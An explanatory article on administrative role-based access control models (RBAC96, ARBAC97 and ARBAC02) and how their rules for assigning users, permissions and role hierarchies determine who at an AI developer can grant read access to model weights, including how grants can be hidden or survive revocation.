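# Administrative role-based access control and who may grant access to AI model weights

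## Who can give someone access to a model's weights?

Role-based access control, which dates back to the shared computers of the 1970s, is a method of deciding who may do what on a computer system. An organisation attaches permissions to roles such as pharmacist or project supervisor and puts people into the roles that fit their jobs, so it doesn't have to keep a separate list of rights for every employee. Administrative role-based access control adds rules for who may change the roles, which the basic method leaves open. At a company that develops AI models, these rules determine, among other things, who can let a person read the files that contain the models' weights.

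Permission to read a model's weights is separate from permission to decide who can read them. *Role-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues, 1996) gives the example of mainframes, where an operator role could access every resource but not change anyone's permissions, while a security-officer role could change permissions but not access the resources. The security officer could still give a colleague the operator's access and ask the colleague for a copy of a file.

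Several people at an AI developer are in that officer's position. Identity administrators manage accounts, groups and role membership across the whole company. Platform administrators run the storage, compute and machine-learning services on which the company keeps and uses its models. Neither group needs permission to read a model to do its job, and neither has to be the weight custodian, the person or group responsible for who may read or copy the model. Any of these administrators could be an insider, someone with legitimate privileges whose possible misuse the company has to consider.

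### Why nobody can recall a copy

A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, and they encode what it can do. A leading model's weights take up terabytes. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, studied how developers could protect models from theft and focused on the weights because they are the product of all the expensive work that goes into a model. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who stole the weights would avoid those costs, but would still need to know the model's architecture, which the file itself may reveal, and have the computing power to run it. RAND estimated the cost of running a model at the time at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

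Once someone copies the weights, most of the developer's other safeguards stop working. Sella Nevo, the first author of that study, explained in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, that a developer can monitor what customers ask of a model on its own servers, but not how a copy is used elsewhere. Whoever holds the weights can also train away the refusals that the developer trained in. A later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), contrasts stolen weights, which are usable at once, with a stolen research technique, which is useful only to a thief with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it.

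In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers whom it approved case by case. The following month, CyberScoop reported, someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan, and copies spread by torrent, a form of file sharing in which people who download a file also pass it on. Meta then appeared to be filing takedown requests, according to Vice. Withdrawing the researchers' approvals would not have recovered the copies. Meta had sent the files outside the company, whereas a developer that keeps its weights on its own servers has more chances to stop a copy, and RAND points out that the size of the files makes copying easier to notice. But removing someone from a role doesn't delete copies made while they had access, so a check that finds a wrong grant a month later may come too late.

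Most people who work with a model never need to read its weights, as RAND also observes. This section covers only permission to read the weights, which is separate from permission to send prompts to the model.

### Users, roles and permissions

The 1996 paper by Sandhu and colleagues defines a family of reference models later named RBAC96. In these models, a *user* is a human being, though the definition can be extended to autonomous agents such as robots, and Sandhu's *Role-Based Access Control* (1997) adds software agents. A *permission* is an approval to perform an action on one or more objects, such as reading a weight file. A *role*, called a *regular role* when it needs to be distinguished from an administrative role, is a job function to which the organisation assigns permissions and users. A user may have many roles, a role may have many users, and several roles may share a permission.

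A role has both users and permissions, while a group, which many systems offer instead, is usually just a set of users. In Unix, for example, two files list everyone who belongs to a group, but to find out what the group can do, an administrator generally has to search the entire file system and check the settings on each file. Sandhu and colleagues therefore say that finding out what a role permits should be about as easy as finding out who is in it. Anyone who wants to know who can read a model's weights needs to know both which roles permit it and who is in those roles.

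Roles can be arranged in a *role hierarchy*, in which senior roles inherit the permissions of junior ones. In a hospital, for example, the physician role is senior to the health-care provider role, so a physician has all the provider's permissions and some more. The hierarchy is a partial order, so two roles cannot each inherit from the other. Users work in sessions, and in each session they activate only the roles they need for the task, so a person may hold permission to read the weights for months without activating the role that grants it.

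The last regular component is the *constraint*, a condition that every arrangement of users, roles and permissions has to meet. The best-known constraints serve separation of duty, the principle that nobody should hold alone all the powers needed to commit a fraud. *The ARBAC97 Model for Role-Based Administration of Roles* (Sandhu, Bhamidipati and Munawer, 1999) gives the example that most organisations will not let one person be both purchasing manager and accounts payable manager, since that person could order from a sham supplier and then pay the bill.

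An organisation enforces this by declaring the two roles mutually exclusive. It can also cap the number of people in a role, or the number of roles that may hold a powerful permission. All such constraints on people work only if each person has exactly one user account, which has to be ensured outside the system. If someone has two, according to the 1996 paper, the controls break down because the software treats them as two people. Whoever creates accounts therefore has some power over every constraint in the system.

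*Administrative roles* mirror regular roles, but their permissions apply to the access system itself, never to data. Their members may change regular roles or the membership of those roles. RBAC96 keeps the two kinds of role and the two kinds of permission disjoint, but one person can still hold a role of each kind unless the organisation adds a constraint that makes administrative and regular roles mutually exclusive. With that constraint, administrators cannot use the access they manage, but like the mainframe's security officer, they can still grant it to others.

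### Four ways to give somebody read access

A small laboratory, for example, has four regular roles. Every employee is meant to be in Staff. Research is senior to Staff, so researchers have all the permissions that Staff members have. Cleared is for people who have passed a security check. WeightRead is the only role that holds the permission read_weights. Maya works in Research, has no clearance, and cannot read the weights.

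RBAC96 gives an exact test for whether she can. Write UA for the set of pairs (user, role) that record who is in which role, PA for the set of pairs (permission, role) that record which role has which permission, and r ≥ s for "r is senior to s, or is the same role". A user u can exercise a permission p if there are roles r and s such that

(u, r) ∈ UA,  r ≥ s,  and (p, s) ∈ PA.

A user has a permission if one of their roles has it directly or inherits it from a junior role. Changing any one of Maya's roles, the permissions assigned to roles, or the role hierarchy can therefore give her access she didn't have.

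The obvious way for an administrator to give Maya access is to add her to WeightRead in UA. This edit gives access only to her, and her name appears in the role's member list.

An administrator who can edit permission assignments (PA) can attach read_weights to Research without changing the members of WeightRead. Maya, every other researcher, and anyone who later joins Research can then read the weights. A reviewer who checks only the members of WeightRead will miss the change, because it appears only in the list of roles that have read_weights.

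The edit to the hierarchy is even harder to notice. If an administrator makes Research senior to WeightRead, members of Research gain access, as before. But no one has joined WeightRead, and it is still the only role that holds read_weights, so neither list changes. In ARBAC97, the administrative model set out in the 1999 paper, Maya is now an *implicit* member of WeightRead, not an explicit one. A cap that lets only one role hold read_weights would block the edit to PA. Whether it would block this edit depends on whether it counts inherited permissions. Sandhu and colleagues raise the same question about caps on users' roles and leave it open.

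These three edits make up administrative authority as the 1996 paper describes it. A fourth power is the ability to change the rules about who may make these edits. Suppose only users with clearance may join WeightRead, and somebody removes that requirement or appoints a friend to assign users to the role. Neither change gives anyone access, but an administrator can then add Maya in the ordinary way, and the record of her assignment will look proper because it complied with the rules in force that day.

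A second layer of administrators could guard the rules, and a third could guard the second. Sandhu and his co-authors thought this unnecessary for a single organisation. In ARBAC97, a chief security officer controls the administrative roles and may in general modify the role hierarchy at will. The layers have to end somewhere, and for most purposes ending them with one trusted officer is reasonable. But in the basic model, that officer has all four powers, and nothing in the model restrains their use. Here, *grant power* means any of the four, since each is an ability to change who holds a permission. Commercial cloud platforms also offer all four, under many other names.

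### The laboratory's four rules

The example laboratory divides the first power, editing role membership, among four people. Each holds one administrative role, and each administrative role has one rule.

| Administrative role | Whom its holder may add | To which regular role |
|---|---|---|
| Onboarding | anyone | Staff |
| ProjectAdmin | a member of Staff | Research |
| SecurityOffice | a member of Staff | Cleared |
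| PlatformAdmin | a user who holds both Research and Cleared | WeightRead |

The middle column lists the roles a user must hold, or must not hold, before the administrator may assign them another. ARBAC97 calls this a *prerequisite condition*. None of the four people may attach permissions to roles, rearrange the hierarchy or change the rules.

Suppose everyone follows the rules and the laboratory hires Tomas to make a model run faster, which requires the weight file. Onboarding puts him in Staff. In either order, the holder of ProjectAdmin sees that he is in Staff and adds him to Research, and the holder of SecurityOffice adds him to Cleared after a check. The holder of PlatformAdmin can then add him to WeightRead. Tomas now passes the test above for the first time, because he is in WeightRead and WeightRead has read_weights. The last step fails for Maya because she is not in Cleared, and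 the holder of PlatformAdmin can neither waive that requirement nor add her to Cleared.

PlatformAdmin makes the final assignment that lets someone read the weights, so the organisation chart might suggest that it decides who gets access. But SecurityOffice and ProjectAdmin can each keep a person out by doing nothing, and nobody can start without Onboarding. These four roles provide separate checks only if each judges the person and not merely the roles that the others have already assigned. How many dishonest insiders it would take to get round the rules needs working out. The table also contains no constraint that bars the four administrators from regular roles. Onboarding may add "anyone", which includes the other three administrators and the holder of Onboarding.

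### Why one small team cannot do it all

With four roles and a few dozen employees, the laboratory could do without all this and let one careful officer make every assignment. Sandhu and colleagues built ARBAC97 for organisations with hundreds or thousands of roles and tens or hundreds of thousands of users, which they conclude a small team of security administrators cannot realistically manage. Yet each added administrator is one more person who can make a bad grant, and policy may drift from what its makers intended. Sandhu and colleagues describe this as a tension between decentralising to scale up and keeping tight control, and they present their model as an advance on the problem without claiming to have solved it.

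Some administrative work is easier to delegate than the rest. A study of 28 organisations by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, summarised in the 1996 paper, found that people move in and out of roles much more often than the roles' permissions change. It also found that organisations wanted administrators who could add and remove people without being able to create roles or change their permissions. Sandhu's 2001 lecture slides, *Administrative RBAC*, instead list changes to both membership and permissions as frequent, with only the role hierarchy changing less often. The hierarchy sets broad policy, and Sandhu expected a few security administrators to control it, while personnel staff assign people to roles and each application's managers decide what the roles permit.

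Companies racing to develop AI have a further reason to loosen access controls, because every extra approval delays an engineer. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that, according to people familiar with OpenAI's practices, anybody there who could access its code could see the technical details of many projects. It also reports that a former researcher, Will DePue, wrote that AI leaders put speed ahead of security. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in its defences. The article is about code and project details and isn't evidence of who could read weights, but the same pressure would apply to weights.

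In the older systems that Sandhu and his co-authors had in mind, an organisation could name a junior security officer to look after certain roles, but the officer then typically received complete control of them, even if the organisation wanted help with only one kind of change. In our laboratory, an officer with that control over WeightRead could add any user to it, change its permissions, and make it junior to Research or any other role, provided this created no loop.

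## How does ARBAC97 limit what an administrator may grant?

ARBAC97 divides the complete control that older systems gave a junior security officer. It has three parts: URA97 covers adding users to roles and removing them, PRA97 covers attaching permissions to roles, and RRA97 covers changes to the role hierarchy. An administrator can have power under one part but not the others, and written rules in each part limit which roles they may act on. *Administrative Scope* (2003), a paper on the same problem, describes the parts as broadly independent models and criticises how they interact.

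Sandhu and colleagues explain the model with an engineering department that runs two projects. The table shows the roles for project 1. Project 2 has matching roles called E2, PE2, QE2 and PL2.

| Role | Who is in it | Directly senior to |
|---|---|---|
| E | every employee | none |
| ED | the engineering department | E |
| E1 | engineers on project 1 | ED |
| PE1 | production engineers on project 1 | E1 |
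| QE1 | quality engineers on project 1 | E1 |
| PL1 | the lead of project 1 | PE1 and QE1 |
| DIR | the director | PL1 and PL2 |

The department also has four administrative roles. PSO1 and PSO2 are the security officers for the two projects. The department security officer, DSO, is senior to both, and the senior security officer, SSO, is senior to DSO. A senior administrative role inherits the powers of its juniors, just as a senior regular role inherits permissions.

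### Adding users to roles

URA97 records who may add whom to which role in a relation called can_assign:

can_assign ⊆ AR × CR × 2^R

ARBAC97 limits which users an administrator may add to which roles through the relation can_assign ⊆ AR × CR × 2^R, where AR is the set of administrative roles, CR is the set of prerequisite conditions that can be written using regular roles, and 2^R is the set of all sets of regular roles. If (a, c, Z) is in can_assign, a member of administrative role a, or of one senior to it, may add any user who meets condition c to any role in Z.

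A condition combines role names with "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬). A user meets the condition x by being in x or in any role senior to x, and meets ¬x otherwise.

Z is usually a *role range*, which gives the lowest and highest roles in a stretch of the hierarchy. A square bracket includes the end point and a round one leaves it out, so [E1, PL1) contains E1, PE1 and QE1 but not PL1. The department's rules are these:

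| Administrative role | Prerequisite condition | Role range | What the range contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSO1 | ED | [E1, PL1) | E1, PE1, QE1 |
| PSO2 | ED | [E2, PL2) | E2, PE2, QE2 |
| DSO | ED | (ED, DIR) | every role in both projects |
| SSO | E | [ED, ED] | ED |
| SSO | ED | (ED, DIR] | every role in both projects, and DIR |

Alice holds PSO1 and Bob is in ED. Alice may add Bob to E1, PE1 or QE1, but not to PL1. If she adds him to PE1, he inherits E1's permissions, so she doesn't need to add him to E1 as well. She cannot add Charlie to any of these roles until a holder of SSO adds him to ED. The holder of SSO must also add Charlie to ED before making him the director.

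The rule for the example laboratory's PlatformAdmin would be (PlatformAdmin, Research ∧ Cleared, [WeightRead, WeightRead]). This is stricter than the everyday use URA97 was designed for. Sandhu and Bhamidipati (1999) argue in *Role-based administration of user-role assignment* that a manager who can give somebody a task should not have to ask anyone else to enrol that person in the roles it requires. That makes sense for most work, but the laboratory wants the manager to have to ask someone else to grant access to weights.

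Ranges save work when the organisation changes. If the department starts a third project, somebody has to write a rule for the new PSO3, but the DSO's range (ED, DIR) includes the new roles automatically. A rule that listed PL1 and PL2 by name would need editing to include PL3. This is a risk with sensitive roles. If somebody creates WeightRead between ED and DIR, every holder of DSO can immediately assign users to it, without anyone having decided that they should. Sandhu and colleagues warn that whoever writes a can_assign rule has to anticipate later changes to the hierarchy.

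Prerequisite conditions can also keep two roles apart. In a second version of the rules, PSO1 has four separate entries:

| Condition the user must meet | Role to which PSO1 may add the user |
|---|---|
| ED | E1 |
| ED ∧ ¬QE1 | PE1 |
| ED ∧ ¬PE1 | QE1 |
| PE1 ∧ QE1 | PL1 |

Alice may now add Bob to PE1, since he is in ED and not in QE1. He then no longer meets the condition for QE1. Likewise, if she adds him to QE1 first, he no longer meets the condition for PE1. The last entry lets her promote somebody who holds both roles, but she can't give anyone both roles herself.

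A holder of DSO can put Bob in both PE1 and QE1, because the DSO's rule requires only membership in ED. Alice may then make him project lead. Mutual exclusion written this way applies only to administrators whose rules include it, so Sandhu and colleagues call it relative.

Any administrator's assignment succeeds only if a can_assign rule authorises it and it satisfies every constraint the organisation has declared. When one officer makes all the assignments, constraints are mostly a convenience, because a careful officer could get much the same result without them. When the organisation delegates the work, constraints let the chief security officer set limits that the other officers cannot waive. Sandhu and colleagues argue that an organisation that has declared two roles mutually exclusive can safely leave individual assignments to others, at least as far as that exclusion is concerned.

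Prerequisite conditions can include only regular roles, so PlatformAdmin's rule cannot require that a new member of WeightRead hold no administrative role. The laboratory would have to declare a constraint to keep its administrators out of WeightRead.

### Removing users from roles

A second relation, can_revoke ⊆ AR × 2^R, specifies who may remove users from roles. If (a, Z) is in it, a member of a, or of an administrative role senior to a, may remove any user from any role in Z. In the department, PSO1 may revoke within [E1, PL1), DSO within (ED, DIR) and SSO within [ED, DIR]. Revocation has no prerequisite condition. Sandhu and colleagues considered adding one so that, for example, the engineering department could remove a transferred employee from sales roles the employee still held. But if sales had the reciprocal rule, the two departments might race to remove the same person from each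 other's roles, and Sandhu and colleagues left conditions out because they lacked evidence that they would be useful.

In URA97, any administrator with the right range can end a user's role membership, whoever granted it. Where file owners control access, by contrast, Alice and Charlie may each have given Bob the same permission, and if Alice withdraws hers, he still has Charlie's. URA97's rule suits weight access because the person cutting somebody off doesn't have to trace and undo several overlapping grants.

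Because of the role hierarchy, removing a user from a role may not take away that role's permissions. *Weak revocation* removes only explicit membership in the named role. If Bob is an explicit member of both E1 and the more senior PE1, and Alice weakly revokes him from E1, he can still use all of E1's permissions through PE1.

*Strong revocation* removes the user from the role and from every role senior to it. It is carried out as a series of weak revocations, and by default either all of them succeed or none takes effect. The paper gives an example in which Alice, as PSO1, strongly revokes four people from E1.

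| User | Roles held | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bob | E1, PE1 | removed from both |
| Cathy | E1, PE1, QE1 | removed from all three |
| Dave | E1, PE1, QE1, PL1 | no effect |
| Eve | E1, PE1, QE1, PL1, DIR | no effect |

Alice's range doesn't include PL1, so she can't fully remove Dave or Eve. A holder of DSO could remove Dave, but only a holder of SSO could remove Eve.

The model also allows an administrator to carry out only the part of a strong revocation that is within their range. Sandhu and Ahn's *Decentralized Group Hierarchies in UNIX* calls this option "continue" and the other "drop". In its example, a project officer chooses "continue" for Frank, a director, which removes him from E1, PE1 and QE1 but leaves him in PL1 and DIR. Frank loses no permissions, because PL1 inherits everything those three roles allow.

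A removal can fail in the same way at the laboratory. Suppose somebody has made Research senior to WeightRead, and the holder of PlatformAdmin may revoke only from WeightRead. Maya can read the weights because she is in Research. A weak revocation from WeightRead does nothing because she isn't an explicit member. A strong revocation also does nothing, because it would have to remove her from Research, which is outside the administrator's range. The administrator can see that Maya has access but can't end it. At least one person who is available in an emergency needs either a revocation range that covers WeightRead and every role senior to it, or the power to undo the change to the hierarchy.

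### What happens to an old grant

URA97 checks a prerequisite condition only when an administrator assigns a role. If Alice adds Bob to PE1 while he is not in QE1, and a holder of DSO later adds him to QE1, Bob keeps PE1 even though Alice could no longer make that assignment. Sandhu and colleagues think this is right, and describe prerequisites as enabling conditions that need not remain true.

The paper's other example concerns someone leaving the department. Charles, who holds SSO, removes Bob from ED, the role that made Bob eligible for PE1. If Charles uses weak revocation, Bob stays in PE1 until a project officer removes him, which lets him leave gradually. With strong revocation, Charles removes him from every engineering role at once, since they are all senior to ED. Charles may also want to prevent new assignments while Bob is leaving. The paper suggests doing this with a role called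 EF, for "engineering frozen", and adding ¬EF to the condition of every rule that assigns people to engineering roles.

URA97 checks prerequisites only when a user is assigned to a role, which matters a great deal for weight access. Tomas was in both Research and Cleared when he was assigned to WeightRead. If his security check lapses and the holder of SecurityOffice removes him from Cleared, he can still read the weights. Strong revocation from Cleared does not help, because it follows the hierarchy, and Cleared is only a prerequisite for WeightRead, not junior to it. A freeze like EF wouldn't help either, as it stops only new assignments.

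The laboratory could make WeightRead senior to Cleared and give SecurityOffice a revocation range that includes both roles. A strong revocation from Cleared would then also remove Tomas from WeightRead, provided that he was in no other role senior to Cleared and outside that range. Alternatively, the laboratory could add a constraint that everyone in WeightRead must also be in Cleared. ARBAC97 assumes that the system enforces constraints whenever an administrator makes a change, so the system would block Tomas's removal from Cleared until somebody had removed him from WeightRead. Without either measure, he keeps his access until an access review finds it.

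Grants also remain in force after the administrator who made them loses the role that allowed them. If Alice loses PSO1, Bob keeps the roles she gave him. Sandhu and colleagues reason that she assigned him because the organisation needed him there, rather than out of personal preference, and that a change in her job does not change his. Whoever takes over her responsibilities can remove him when his work changes.

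This reasoning works when the holder of PlatformAdmin moves to another post, since the engineers who run the models should not suddenly lose access. It works less well when an administrator is dismissed for adding friends to WeightRead, because the friends stay in the role until somebody removes them one by one. The model doesn't help to find them, because the relation UA doesn't record who made each assignment or when. In their own implementation, Sandhu and Bhamidipati kept a separate log of every attempted assignment and revocation and its outcome. If such a log also named the administrator, the laboratory could find all the grants made by one person.

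URA97 leaves the creation and deletion of users to a central office, so deleting a departing employee's account is a separate operation from removing them from Staff. At the laboratory, even a strong revocation from Staff would remove Tomas only from Staff and Research, because Cleared and WeightRead are not senior to either.

### Attaching permissions to roles

PRA97 treats permissions much as URA97 treats users. Its relation can_assignp has the same form as can_assign, but the prerequisite condition concerns which roles have a permission. If (a, c, Z) is in the relation, a member of a may assign any permission that meets condition c to any role in Z. The department has matching rules for projects 1 and 2, and those for project 1 are as follows.

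| Administrative role | Condition the permission must meet | Role to which it may be attached |
|---|---|---|
| DSO | DIR | PL1 |
| PSO1 | PL1 ∧ ¬QE1 | PE1 |
| PSO1 | PL1 ∧ ¬PE1 | QE1 |

These rules let administrators pass permissions down the hierarchy. A holder of DSO may grant a project lead any permission the director has. Alice may then grant any of the project lead's permissions to the production engineers or to the quality engineers, but not the same permission to both.

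If DIR alone has read_weights, the director is the only person in the department who can read the weights. The holder of DSO attaches the permission to PL1 so that the project lead can read them as well. Alice can now attach it to PE1, which gives access to every production engineer on the project. Under the first set of can_assign rules, she can also add anybody in ED to PE1. She cannot assign anyone to PL1 or DIR, but after a single decision by the DSO she can let anyone in the department read the weights. Each set of rules looks modest on its own, and the person who wrote one may never have seen the other.

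Withdrawing a permission has the same pitfalls as removing a user, but in the opposite direction along the role hierarchy. The relation can_revokep defines who may detach permissions from which roles. Weak revocation removes a permission from one role, which may still inherit it from a junior role. If the DSO weakly revokes read_weights from PL1 after Alice has attached it to PE1, the project lead can still read the weights. Strong revocation removes the permission from the role and from every junior role that holds it directly. By default, it removes nothing if any of those roles is outside the administrator's range.

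Sandhu and colleagues recognise that a project lead may have sensitive permissions that a project officer should not pass on. They suggest putting these permissions in a role and requiring, in every can_assignp rule, that the permission being assigned not belong to that role. At the laboratory, WeightRead can serve as this role. If every rule includes ¬WeightRead, no delegated administrator can attach read_weights to Research, because the permission already belongs to WeightRead.

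The protection depends on every rule having the ¬WeightRead condition, and one new rule without it reopens the route. It also depends on who may detach permissions from WeightRead, because read_weights would pass the ¬WeightRead test once an administrator removed it from that role. The administrator could then attach it elsewhere if it met the rest of the condition, so it is simpler to keep WeightRead out of every delegated revocation range.

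The condition also applies to the permission, not the data. A backup of the weight file is a separate object with its own read permission, which somebody must also assign to WeightRead. The ARBAC97 paper suggests that a more direct solution than this use of prerequisites might be useful, but does not propose one.

ARBAC97 calls a role that contains only permissions an *ability* and a role that contains only users a *group*. An ability lets an administrator attach a package of permissions to a role in one step, such as all the permissions needed to open a bank account. A developer might have a similar package, including read_weights, for running a model, and an administrator may attach it to a role without thinking of this as granting access to the weights. Once somebody has assigned a group to WeightRead, anyone who later joins the group can read the weights, so the laboratory has to know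 who controls the group's membership.

### Changing the hierarchy

The relation can_modify ⊆ AR × 2^R authorises creating and deleting roles, and adding and deleting links between them. Its ranges always exclude their end points. In the department, DSO has the range (ED, DIR), and PSO1 has (E1, PL1), which contains PE1 and QE1. The paper's example also gives PSO1 the corresponding range for project 2.

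A change inside a range can affect roles outside it. Suppose the DSO has created a role X senior to QE1 and a role Y junior to PE1, and neither X nor Y is in Alice's range. If Alice makes QE1 senior to PE1, two roles in her range, X becomes senior to Y through them and inherits all of Y's permissions. If Y has read_weights and X is for visiting auditors, Alice's change lets the auditors read the weights.

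In their 1997 outline of the model, Sandhu and colleagues said the system could stop the DSO from creating X and Y in those positions, stop Alice from adding the link, or tolerate the side effect. The completed RRA97 stops the DSO, because stopping Alice would let the DSO's actions interfere with her freedom to manage her own range.

Sandhu and Munawer's *The RRA97 Model for Role-Based Administration of Role Hierarchies* requires every range in can_modify to be *encapsulated*, which means that all the roles inside it have the same relation to the roles outside. For a range (x, y), any outside role senior to a role inside must be y or senior to y, and any outside role junior to a role inside must be x or junior to x. The role X breaks this requirement because it is senior to QE1 but not to PL1.

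This closes the gap. If an edit inside the range creates a chain from an outside role s down through the range to another outside role t, then s is senior to some role inside, so s must be y or senior to it. Likewise, t is junior to some role inside, so t must be x or junior to it. Since y is senior to x, s was already senior to t before the edit.

Other rules keep the ranges encapsulated as the hierarchy changes. One range may lie inside another, but two ranges may not partially overlap. A new role must go between a suitable parent and child. Under RRA97, for example, the DSO cannot create a role X directly below DIR and directly above QE1, because QE1 belongs to the inner range (E1, PL1) and DIR is neither in that range nor one of its end points. A similar rule applies to new links.

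Encapsulation protects roles outside a range from that range's administrator, but it does not protect the roles inside. If WeightRead lay between ED and DIR, the DSO could make E1 senior to it, and everybody in project 1 could read the weights. Even without that change, the director would inherit read_weights. WeightRead therefore belongs outside every delegated range, where only the chief security officer can connect it to other roles.

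RRA97's deletion rules also matter when access must be shut off quickly. An administrator cannot delete a role that a can_assign, can_revoke or can_modify rule uses as an end point, because the rule would then refer to a role that no longer exists. PlatformAdmin's rule names WeightRead, so an administrator can only make WeightRead *inactive*. Members of an inactive role cannot activate it, but senior roles still inherit its permissions. Deactivating WeightRead would stop Tomas from reading the weights, but Maya could still read them if Research were senior to WeightRead.

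Deleting a link can also leave access in place. If Research is senior to a role called Evaluation, which is senior to WeightRead, and an administrator deletes the link between Research and Evaluation, Research is still senior to WeightRead. RRA97 keeps the relationships that the deleted link implied, so the administrator has to delete the link between Research and WeightRead separately.

### Who controls the rules

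None of these rules binds the chief security officer, who also appoints the holders of PSO1, DSO and SSO. The holder of SSO, unlike the chief security officer, must follow the can_assign rules. At the laboratory, the chief security officer could appoint a new PlatformAdmin, drop Cleared from the condition for WeightRead, or attach read_weights to Staff. The constraints on delegated administrators would not prevent these changes, because the same officer controls those constraints.

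In working systems, whoever ran the underlying machine held this position. Sandhu and Bhamidipati implemented URA97 in the Oracle database with stored procedures, programs that run with their owner's privileges. An officer such as Alice calls a procedure named ASSIGN, which checks that she holds the administrative role she claims, looks up the rules for that role, tests whether the user meets the condition, and then makes the assignment. Alice never needs the power to grant roles directly. The database administrator owns the procedures, the rule tables and the log, and also sets the rules.

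Sandhu and Ahn's Unix version does something similar with programs that run with the rights of a special group that has no human members. Root, the account with unlimited power over the machine, owns the files that hold the memberships and rules, and anyone who can use that account can edit the files without calling the programs. At an AI developer, the platform administrator has this access, and dividing powers among the other officers would not restrain that administrator.

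The two operating systems differed in how many groups one person could use at once. Unix has no group hierarchy, so the programs add a member of a senior group to all its junior groups. A widely used network file system for Unix allowed only 16 groups at a time. With two projects, DIR already has 10 juniors, so a department with hundreds of projects would exceed that limit. Sandhu and Ahn give the Windows NT limit as 993 in *Group Hierarchies with Decentralized User Assignment in Windows NT*. The Unix version also lacks sessions, so all of a person's groups are active from login. A member of a group that can read the weights would have that access during all their other work.

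The other parts of the model were less fully implemented. *An Oracle Implementation of the PRA97 Model for Permission-Role Assignment* (Sandhu and Bhamidipati, 1998) describes an implementation of PRA97 for one database. Doing the same on Unix or Windows NT was harder, because those systems record permissions in lists attached to each file. As of 1999 nobody had implemented RRA97, so its protection against side effects in the hierarchy existed only on paper, though Sandhu and colleagues expected no major obstacle to implementing it. They also considered it challenging to configure the model in detail, and no easier to analyse the consequences of a given configuration.

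## What did ARBAC02 and its rivals change?

In ARBAC97, membership in a regular role such as ED both gives people permissions and makes them eligible for a project officer to assign to further roles. Oh and Sandhu (2002), in *A Model for Role Administration Using Organization Structure*, trace most of ARBAC97's faults to this double use. Their revision, ARBAC02, keeps the lists of eligible people and permissions outside the roles. Two rival models changed more. SARBAC (2003) uses the structure of the role hierarchy to determine which roles each administrator controls, while UARBAC (2007) ignores the hierarchy and treats users and roles as objects with their own access permissions.

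### Faults in ARBAC97

Oh and Sandhu use a version of the department's rules in which PSO1 may add somebody to QE1 only if they are already in E1, and to E1 only if they are already in ED. When John joins as a quality engineer, administrators have to add him to E, ED, E1 and QE1 in that order, which may take two or more officers. The system then stores four records for him, although the last one alone gives him all his permissions. For a thousand such employees, it stores 4,000 records when 1,000 would be enough.

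This fault is smaller than the count suggests. Sandhu and colleagues' published rules require only ED for QE1, which saves a step. Administrators can also weakly revoke the intermediate memberships once John is in QE1, because URA97 counts a member of a senior role as a member of its juniors. By the same definition, an engineer removed from ED still meets the condition ED through QE1, although *An Effective Role Administration Model Using Organization Structure* (Oh, Sandhu and Zhang, 2006) warns that PSO1 may lose authority over him.

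The restriction on who can be eligible is harder to work around. Suppose the department sorts its staff into pools H1, H2 and H3, and requires production engineers to come from H1 and quality engineers from H2. ARBAC97's conditions can mention only regular roles, so someone would have to add H1 and H2 to the role hierarchy just to sort people.

Permission assignment has the same faults and one more, which is that an officer who may pass on a role's permissions may pass on all of them unless every rule excludes the sensitive ones. ARBAC99, an intermediate version, allows *immobile* memberships, which let somebody use a role but don't qualify them for further assignments. Oh and Sandhu object that this requires keeping more information about the pools.

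Their most serious example is a permission leak. Suppose the department has a role QL, directly senior to QE1 but outside PSO1's range. PL1 has read_weights, and a rule lets PSO1 attach PL1's permissions to QE1. Alice, who holds PSO1, attaches read_weights to QE1. QL inherits everything that QE1 has, so its members can now read the weights, even though Alice has no authority over QL and whoever manages QL took no part.

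RRA97 would prevent this leak in the department Sandhu and colleagues describe, because a role like QL would break the encapsulation of PSO1's range. The leak requires an officer who may assign permissions in a project but not edit its hierarchy. The fault still matters because that is a sensible way to limit an officer.

### Separate pools for people and permissions

ARBAC02 adds two trees of organisation units, one for users (OS-U) and one for permissions (OS-P). In the example, the production division, PRD, contains the engineering department, ED, which contains the projects PJ1 and PJ2. Human resources assigns each employee to a unit in the user tree, and IT assigns each permission to a unit in the permission tree.

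Let OT be the set of units. UUA ⊆ U × OT records which users belong to which units, and PPA ⊆ P × OT does the same for permissions. Write v ⊑ x for "v is x, or lies within x", and put @ before a unit's name to distinguish it from a role. Then

user u meets @x if there is a unit v ⊑ x with (u, v) ∈ UUA,

permission p meets @x if there is a unit v ⊑ x with (p, v) ∈ PPA.

The pool @ED therefore contains everything filed under ED, PJ1 or PJ2. Conditions can mix units with regular roles, which work as before, and ¬ reverses either kind of test. (The 2006 paper prints the negated test for roles with its inequality the wrong way round, so that a user in E1 would fail ¬QE1. The 2002 version is the sound one.)

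These are the main rules for project 1 and the officers above it:

| Administrative role | May assign | Condition | Role range |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSO1 | users | @PJ1 ∧ ¬QE1 | PE1 |
| PSO1 | users | @PJ1 ∧ ¬PE1 | QE1 |
| DSO | users | @ED | (ED, DIR) |
| SSO | users | @ED | (ED, DIR] |
| PSO1 | permissions | @PJ1 | [E1, PL1) |
| DSO | permissions | @ED | [ED, DIR) |
| SSO | permissions | @ED | [E, DIR] |

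To make John a quality engineer, human resources adds (John, PJ1) to UUA. Alice then asks to add him to QE1. He meets the condition because he is in PJ1 and not in PE1, so the system adds (John, QE1) to UA. He inherits the permissions of E1, ED and E. The procedure takes two steps however senior the role is. It leaves one record in UA and one in UUA, so a thousand employees need 2,000 records. If the department wants production engineers to come from H1, it adds a unit H1 and the rule (PSO1, @H1, [PE1, PE1]), without changing the role hierarchy.

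ARBAC02 also assigns permissions from the bottom up, whereas officers previously handed them down from senior roles. Officers now take permissions from the pools and attach common ones to junior roles and special ones to senior roles. Permissions that every employee needs go to E, those that everyone on project 1 needs go to E1, and senior roles inherit the rest of what they need from the roles below them.

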